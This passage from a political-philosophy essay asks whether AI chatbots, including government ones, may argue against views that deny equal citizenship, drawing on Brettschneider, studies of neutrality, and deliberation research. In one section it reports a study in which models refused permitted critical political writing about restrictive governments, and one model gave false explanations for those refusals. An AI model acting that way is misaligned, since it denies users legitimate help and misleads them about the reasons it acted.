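Both companies also restrict how their models may influence people. Anthropic allows Claude to use evidence, arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. Fox sets a similar limit on emotional appeals by the state. OpenAI says its models should have no agenda of their own and should not steer users by leaving out facts or viewpoints. Users may ask for persuasive political writing, but not for messages designed to manipulate particular people or groups. In the first draft of its Model Spec, OpenAI went further and told the model not to try to change anyone's mind.

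Neither company wants its models to campaign against illiberal views. A chatbot that followed either document would answer the NPD voter if he raised the subject, whereas Brettschneider's state would send him a leaflet even if he hadn't.

### Is a neutral answer possible?

The American order and the developers' documents all set some kind of neutrality as a goal. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, argue that no AI system can be fully neutral, in the sense of not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Moving to the centre does not make a system neutral, because moderate views are political positions too. Neither does staying silent, because silence helps whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality favours particular values, such as tolerance and civility. The technical obstacles are biases in training data and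 human raters, and randomness in models' word choice, which means that a system balanced on average could still lean one way in a particular answer.

The argument that neutrality favours tolerance is a sound objection to impartiality between all viewpoints. Liberal neutrality never required such impartiality, so Rawls could accept the argument. It is a bigger problem for the American order, which forbids undisclosed ideological judgements but leaves unclear whether a belief in equal citizenship counts as one.

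Fisher and colleagues still think partial neutrality is worth having, and they borrow from Raz the idea that neutrality is a matter of degree. They describe eight ways to approximate it, four for a single response, three for a whole system and one for the range of systems on the market. The table applies each to an invented question, "Should Muslims be allowed to vote?"

| Level | Approximation | What it would mean for the question |
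|---|---|---|
| Response | Refusal | The system declines to answer |
| Response | Avoidance | It says who can vote under current law |
| Response | Reasonable pluralism | It sets out every view it counts as reasonable |
| Response | Output transparency | It says yes and labels the answer as favouring equality |
| System | Uniform neutrality | It gives an NPD voter and his Muslim neighbour much the same answer |
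| System | Reflective neutrality | The NPD voter gets a system that shares his bias |
| System | System transparency | The developer discloses the system's general bias |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Different systems give different answers |

Fisher and colleagues rate the methods on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control. None does well on all five. Refusal, for instance, is clear and fair, but they point out it could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. They take reasonable pluralism from Rawls but note that he left "reasonable" vague. If the word is used as in his theory, an AI system should present only the case for equal voting rights, but if it means "widely held", a party can get its view included by winning enough supporters.

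Uniform neutrality scores best in Fisher and colleagues' comparison, failing only on users' control. It means that a system M should give nearly the same answer to a question x whatever background information comes with it, so that M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L) for two sets of background information, K and L. This makes the system neutral between users but not between views. A system that told everyone that Muslims should not vote would satisfy the formula. Diversity has a similar weakness. Fisher and colleagues measure it by how much the answers of different systems vary, so a chatbot that rejected equal citizenship would increase it.

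### Which governments will a chatbot criticise?

A system can also treat every user alike and still protect some governments from criticism. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested for this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 it put seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two were for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, three were for an opinion, and two were for material about violence.

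Of the ten places the board asked about, five actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, the board named four targets, such as the president or the government in general, and it made every request five times. In total it made 14,000 requests, of which 13,524 produced a usable response. The board wrote in English from an Australian internet address, so none of the restrictive laws applied to the user.

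The models refused to write 14% of the critical flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The gap did not appear for other requests. The models refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for both groups of places, and they nearly always refused to write about violence.

The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of the critical requests about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, while xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of either. Claude Sonnet 4 also refused nearly half the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places, a gap that Taiwan's own laws cannot explain.

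Some models gave false explanations for their refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request to write a flyer against the Thai king, the Saudi crown prince or China's president, and sometimes said that it did not write such things about any political leader. But it wrote all five requested flyers against President Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who saw only the refusal would have thought that Anthropic applied the same rule to all leaders.

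When models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive places, usually because of the danger. That advice makes much more sense for someone in Bangkok than for someone in Brisbane. Concern for protesters' safety may also explain why models refused to write some of the flyers, but it hardly explains why they refused to write limericks.

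The Oversight Board could not tell whether the refusals came from training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions. It used few prompts and only one language, and companies have since released newer models. It also tested criticism of governments rather than of citizens who deny others' equality. The two overlap when a government denies a minority equality, because the minority then needs help to criticise the government.

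Training data may influence what AI systems say about illiberal views. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a study, published in *Nature* in May, in which American university researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It replied in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that the answer depends on how one defines democracy. Fortune (2026) also reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The *Nature* researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, but they expect governments to try.

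If they are right, a government can affect what a foreign company's chatbot says without buying, regulating or even contacting the company, by controlling much of what people publish in the government's own language. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. Neither measure would reveal a bias that a model had absorbed from its training data without the company noticing. To find such a bias, developers would have to ask their models the same political questions in many languages and about many governments. The board's call for human rights checks at every stage of development covers part of this.

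## Does an AI that serves a majority have the state's permission to persuade?

Suppose seven in ten people in a country think Muslims should not hold public office, and a company trains a chatbot to give the answers most people there prefer. The chatbot then argues, politely, for keeping Muslims out of office. Brettschneider's theory gives the chatbot no permission to do this, because it allows a state to argue for free and equal citizenship, not for whatever most citizens believe. If opinion reversed, the chatbot would defend a view the state may also defend, but the state may defend that view whether or not most people hold it.

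Brettschneider makes this distinction when he discusses the senators who questioned Samuel Alito about his Princeton club. When they appealed to equal citizenship, he writes, they spoke for the values that the state's legitimacy depends on, not merely for their constituents. A senator whose voters all approved of the club would have had the same reason to object to it.

Abner Greene's rival theory lets a state argue for whatever a majority thinks true or good, so it seems more promising for an AI that serves a majority. But Greene gives that permission to governments, which voters can remove. He also requires governments to identify themselves as the speaker and to leave people able to hear other speakers, so majority support is not enough for him either.

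Brettschneider's article does not discuss AI, so any permission for an AI system to persuade has to be inferred from what he says about officials, teachers and citizens. The system might speak for the state, represent what most people want, or argue as any citizen is allowed to.

### Speaking for the state

The argument from delegation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A legitimate state may argue against views that deny free and equal citizenship.
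2. It may do this through others, such as teachers and press officers.
3. A government gives the task to an AI system.
4. So the system may argue against those views on the state's behalf.

This argument can succeed, but a state can pass on only the permission it has, so the same limits on means and substance apply to the AI. If voters elect a government that orders its chatbot to argue that Muslims should not hold office, the order does not give the chatbot permission, because the state itself may not argue for that view.

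The third premise will also often be false, because a ministry that buys a general-purpose chatbot for its staff has not authorized it to speak for the country. In *Rust v. Sullivan*, the US Supreme Court treated doctors at federally funded clinics as speaking for the government. Brettschneider finds this dubious, partly because the doctors probably did not see themselves as promoting a government message. Boston lost its case about the flags outside City Hall because no official had reviewed them beforehand. If the same reasoning applies to chatbots, a government speaks through one only when officials have decided what it should argue and checked that it does.

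A chatbot that speaks for the state has less freedom than the official it replaces. Brettschneider lets officials give their personal opinions on disputed questions when they speak for themselves, and German ministers may say things at a party rally that they may not publish on a ministry website. A city's chatbot always speaks for the city, so neither allowance applies to it.

The AI also has to give public reasons. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) explains, in discussing automated decision systems, that these reasons can draw on common sense and uncontroversial science, but not on one person's religious or philosophical doctrine. A language model is trained on sermons as well as constitutions, and its most persuasive argument to a Catholic resident might be one from papal teaching. Its developers would still have to rule that argument out.

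### Speaking for most people

A company might say that its chatbot needs no appointment from the state because it already represents the public:

1. The state may argue with citizens because it represents the public.
2. Developers train an AI system on the preferences of a great many people, so it represents the public too.
3. So the system may argue with citizens as the state does.

On Brettschneider's account, the state may argue because it is explaining the reasons for everyone's rights, including the rights of people most of the public dislikes, so the first premise misstates his theory. *Justice After Identity* (2026) makes a related point about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions, preferences or values. A system can reflect majority values and still seriously burden minorities. The paper therefore treats preferences as evidence of how a system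 should behave, but not as the final standard.

The second premise is doubtful as well. *Justice After Identity* warns of "alignment-induced consensus", in which one moderate answer hides clusters of judgements based on incompatible values. Suppose a company asks 100 people how firmly its chatbot should defend Muslims' right to hold office, on a scale from 0 to 10. Sixty answer 10 and forty answer 0. The average is 6, so a system built to match it would defend the right half-heartedly, which none of them wanted. A system that followed the majority would defend the right firmly, but would stop defending it if 11 people changed sides.

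Adding up opinions is also a poor way to authorise someone to speak. *AI and Democratic Publics* observes that the engineers who build AI favour technocratic approaches that focus on efficiently combining beliefs people already hold. People who are paid to choose the better of two draft answers are not appointing anyone to speak for them. An election adds up opinions too, but only after a campaign in which people argue with one another, and it produces a government they can later remove.

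A better version of the argument would rest on what people would think after a fair discussion. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses *deliberative polls* as a standard for judging AI's influence. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the survey again. The researchers had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models. Most discussed a policy topic from earlier deliberative polls, such as tax reform or climate targets, and the rest talked about travel. Across 65 proposals, the policy conversations tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had. Talking about travel had no such effect.

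The gap between the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than human opponents do, though they could not confirm this.

One advantage of their test is that people can accept it without first agreeing on which way opinion should move. But Hewitt and colleagues say that companies should not train models to pass it, and that a model could produce the same changes by a different process. The test also cannot give an AI permission to argue about equal rights, because those rights do not depend on how a discussion turns out. If a sample of citizens deliberated carefully and moved towards barring Muslims from office, Brettschneider's state would still have to tell them they were wrong.

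*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) looks instead for principles that people with very different outlooks could support. It argues that if there is a global consensus of this kind on human rights, developers could align AI with those rights without dominating people or imposing values on them. A chatbot built this way would defend a Muslim's right to hold office even if a majority opposed it.

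That is a much better account of what an AI should say when the subject comes up, but it no longer relies on a majority. It also doesn't give the AI the state's standing, just as agreeing with every line of her country's constitution doesn't entitle a citizen to speak for the country.

### Arguing as a citizen would

Nobody needs official permission to tell a racist that he is wrong. Brettschneider thinks citizens have a duty to do so, and he finds the same idea in Mill, whose hope that truth would win out depended on people arguing against false opinions. That suggests a simpler case for AI:

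1. Any citizen may argue against illiberal views without official authority.
2. An AI system can argue as well as a citizen can.
3. So an AI system may argue against them too.

The conclusion follows only if being able to argue gives an AI the standing of a citizen. Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, rejected that premise in a July 2025 radio interview about Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) quotes him as saying that freedom of speech "belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence".

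Many philosophers would agree with him, at least about current systems. Brown (2026) reviews their reasons in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*. Christian List thinks an AI system could be an agent, but that it would need consciousness to have rights for its own sake, and that current computers are not conscious. Butlin and Viebahn argue that language models cannot make assertions, because only a speaker whom others can sanction can assert something, and losing credibility is not bad for a chatbot. Brown adds that people can reflect on what they have said and then endorse or reject it, even if they often don't, and he doubts that AI systems can. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication to argue that chatbots are not proper communicative agents, because they adapt to what users type but do not reconsider the norms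 they act on.

These arguments could become outdated. Brown notes Eric Schwitzgebel's view that nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious and that this uncertainty will probably last. *Artificial Persons* (2026) raises the question of whether AI systems that might have Rawls's two moral powers, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, are persons. Rawls attributes those powers to citizens, so his followers would find it hard to dismiss such a system as a mere tool.

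Even if an AI had a citizen's standing to argue, that standing would not justify persuading people on a majority's behalf. A citizen who argues with a racist uses her own sense of justice, but a system built to repeat what most people prefer does not use one, so the more faithfully it serves the majority, the weaker its claim to argue as a citizen.

An AI's permission to persuade might instead rest on its users' right to hear it. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the US Supreme Court recognised that Americans had an interest in hearing Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, although it let the government refuse him a visa. Brown's *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (Blog of the APA, 2026) cites Cass Sunstein's argument that restrictions on AI output need a justification if people want to receive it, even though the machine has no rights. Brown adds that a right to information might also support regulation.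 If citizens need to be well informed, a government might have a duty to make chatbots present several views.

The listener's right supports letting an AI answer questions. If an NPD voter asks a chatbot whether Muslims should have the same rights as he does, a law that stopped it from saying yes would deny him an argument he asked for. The right doesn't support letting the chatbot raise the subject unprompted, for example when he asks for a recipe.

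The developer may also have free speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' moderation rules as expression. Brown thinks that if this is right, a company's choices about what its chatbot may say are arguably expression too. But he sees room for doubt, since users may not take a rule against sexual conversations, for example, as a message. If companies do have this right, a company is free to build a chatbot that argues for equality, just as a newspaper is free to publish editorials.

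Fisher and colleagues hold that principles of neutrality written for the state also apply to AI developers. That seems too strict for a small company with an openly partisan chatbot, which is much like a small magazine, but it is more plausible for a system that most of a country relies on. An ordinary citizen is one voice among many. When Francesca tries to talk her friend Marco out of supporting Lega Nord, she may lose the argument, and she risks the friendship. A chatbot that talks to millions of people has a reach more like the state's and faces no such risks.

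A company therefore has a citizen's freedom to argue about anything, including whether the Catholic Church should ordain women, only if it presents its chatbot as one private voice. If it wants the chatbot to speak for everyone, it needs authority from the state and has to accept the state's limits.

### One speech or a million conversations

Even a system properly authorized by the state would speak to people very differently from a minister. The table compares a chancellor's televised speech with private conversations between citizens and a government chatbot.

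| Condition | Televised speech | Private AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| People know who is speaking | Yes | Only if the government makes it clear |
| Everyone can criticise the same message | Yes | No, each user may get a different argument |
| Someone is answerable | The chancellor | Perhaps a minister, perhaps the supplier |
| People can walk away | Yes | Yes, unless they need the chatbot for a service |
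| The speaker gives reasons | Sometimes | Usually, though some may be false |
| Other voices remain audible | Yes, opponents can reply in public | Not within the conversation |

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports evidence that people resist opposing views less when they hear them from a chatbot, because they see chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading. This could do some good, as early evidence suggests that hearing an opposing view from a chatbot can reduce hostility towards other groups. But if the view is the government's, some of the effect may depend on a mistake about who is speaking. A clear label would correct the mistake, and a state that believes in giving its reasons openly should accept that the label might make the chatbot less persuasive.

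Governments also have to consider what people think of being persuaded by a machine. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), which concerns campaigns in the United States and Britain, argues that if people think AI outreach damages public debate, it could have consequences well beyond any opinions it changes. The same could be true if a government used AI to defend equal citizenship, especially among citizens who already distrust the government.

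Journalists can criticize a public speech the same evening, but they cannot see private conversations with a chatbot. Schiller's worry that voters cannot punish official speech they do not notice therefore applies especially strongly here. Suppose a city's chatbot has a million conversations a year, and in one out of every 2,000 it wrongly accuses someone who opposes affirmative action of denying minorities' equality. It would make 500 false accusations a year. If a journalist obtained 1,000 of the conversations, chosen at random, the chance that none contained a false accusation would be (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or about 61%.

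Defenders of AI persuasion can reply that a chatbot, unlike a canvasser, can keep a complete record of what it said. An auditor who read 6,000 of the conversations would have only about a 5% chance of missing the problem. That is a manageable amount of reading, and no city could check what its teachers say in class nearly as thoroughly.

But the record also contains what the citizens said. A city that kept a list of residents who had told its chatbot that Muslims should not hold office would have information that the police in Brettschneider's Invasive State would want. Residents who knew about the list might reasonably fear a penalty, and the city would then be putting pressure on their beliefs after all. Auditors can avoid much of this danger by writing test conversations, and the city can remove names from real conversations and delete those conversations quickly. The city should also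 publish the chatbot's instructions under the name of an official who has to defend them, because a log doesn't show who is responsible for what the chatbot said.

A user can normally close the chatbot window, but this is harder for someone who needs the chatbot to get something done. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (2025) examines a city chatbot for 311, the US phone number for non-emergency city services. It warns that irrelevant information may annoy citizens and that misinformation may erode their trust in civic systems. A resident who wants the city to fix a streetlight should not have to sit through an argument about equality first, however good it is.

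Greene's condition is that the state must not be the only voice people can hear. This is hard to apply to a conversation between a user and a chatbot. The user can always consult a different chatbot, but that may not help much. Hewitt and colleagues tested six models, each from a different company, and found no significant overall difference in their effects on opinion, although users rated the conversations quite differently. People who want to hear another side may still need newspapers, political parties and neighbours.

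### Answering one person's reasons

A chancellor giving a speech has to guess why people want to exclude Muslims, but a chatbot can ask a man for his reasons in private and respond to them. Formosa, Kashyap and Sahebi (2024), in *Generative AI and the Future of Democratic Citizenship*, argue that AI could make reasoned debate available to every citizen. Bruce Ackerman and James Fishkin once proposed Deliberation Day, a public holiday on which everyone would discuss politics with expert help, but it would have needed far too many people and rooms, whereas AI systems already run on people's phones. Formosa and colleagues also hope that AI could reduce *argumentative inequality*, the gap between citizens who are good at arguing their case and those who are not.

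This is the strongest point in favor of AI persuasion on Brettschneider's own terms, since he wants the state to give its reasons to every citizen. But a system that makes citizens more equal to one another may argue much better than any of them, so a citizen's failure to answer it does not necessarily show that he is wrong. Formosa and colleagues also warn that these systems can produce false or biased information, and in the persuasion trials the methods that made models more convincing also made them less accurate. If the system learns what moves a particular user, its developers would have to observe Fox's limit and appeal to feeling only to help that user notice relevant reasons.

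Privacy can also spare people from humiliation. *Bridging the Divide* (Willis, 2026) describes how language models could let people test their reasons and explore opposing views without the personal risks of arguing with someone they know. A man who half believes that immigrants are ruining his town might ask a chatbot questions he would never ask at work. An official denunciation would not give him that chance and might make him defensive.

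Willis's proposal suits a person who wants to examine his own opinion. The case would be different if a government used the same private setting to persuade him without telling him, because he would have let his guard down thinking he was talking to a discussion partner.

### Three remarks to a city's chatbot

Suppose a city runs a chatbot with published instructions, and a resident asks it where to vote in the council election. He also says that members of a religious minority should be barred from office, that affirmative action is unfair, and that only men should be priests. Neither Brettschneider nor Billingham discusses such a case, so these answers are inferred from their principles.

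**Barring a minority from office.** The chatbot may tell the resident plainly that it disagrees. Even Billingham's thin version of equal citizenship includes the right to stand for office, so the narrowest version of the state's permission covers the remark. The chatbot could explain that people of every religion have to obey the council's decisions and so have an equal claim to help make them. It could add that the same rule protects the resident if his own religion ever becomes unpopular. It might also ask why he holds this view. If he believes that the minority's politicians take orders from a foreign government, it can tell him what the evidence shows.

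The chatbot should make clear that he is free to keep his opinion. It may not insult him, report him, or make him hear the argument before giving him the address of his polling station. If he says he would rather not discuss it, the chatbot should give him the address and drop the subject.

If a resident opposes affirmative action, the city's chatbot may explain the law and, if he wants, set out the main arguments on each side. It must not tell him that he is against equality, because Brettschneider regards opposition to affirmative action as a plausible interpretation of equal citizenship. If the city has its own affirmative action policy, the chatbot can give the council's reasons for it and attribute them to the council. It should treat a resident who says that race-blind hiring is unfair in the same way. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) calls for a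 clear and consistent definition of neutrality for AI systems, and the city would need one to check that its chatbot treats both residents alike.

The resident could be hiding a worse opinion behind a respectable one. Brettschneider notes that Alito's Princeton club at one point claimed to oppose only affirmative action, though news reports made this hard to believe. He also mentions David Duke, a former Klan leader whose organisation said it wanted equal treatment for all races. In those cases people could compare the claim with a public record. The chatbot has only a few sentences from a stranger, so it should take him at his word. If he goes on to say that Black people do not belong in universities at all, his view is clear and the chatbot may argue with him.

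The chatbot should offer no opinion on the male-only priesthood, because Brettschneider exempts it from the state's criticism. A language model could easily produce a theological argument for or against women priests, but the question is still not the city's business. If the resident asks whether the law allows a church to ordain only men, the chatbot can tell him what the law says. If he adds that women should not be mayors either, he is talking about public office again, and the chatbot may answer him as it answered his remark about the religious minority.
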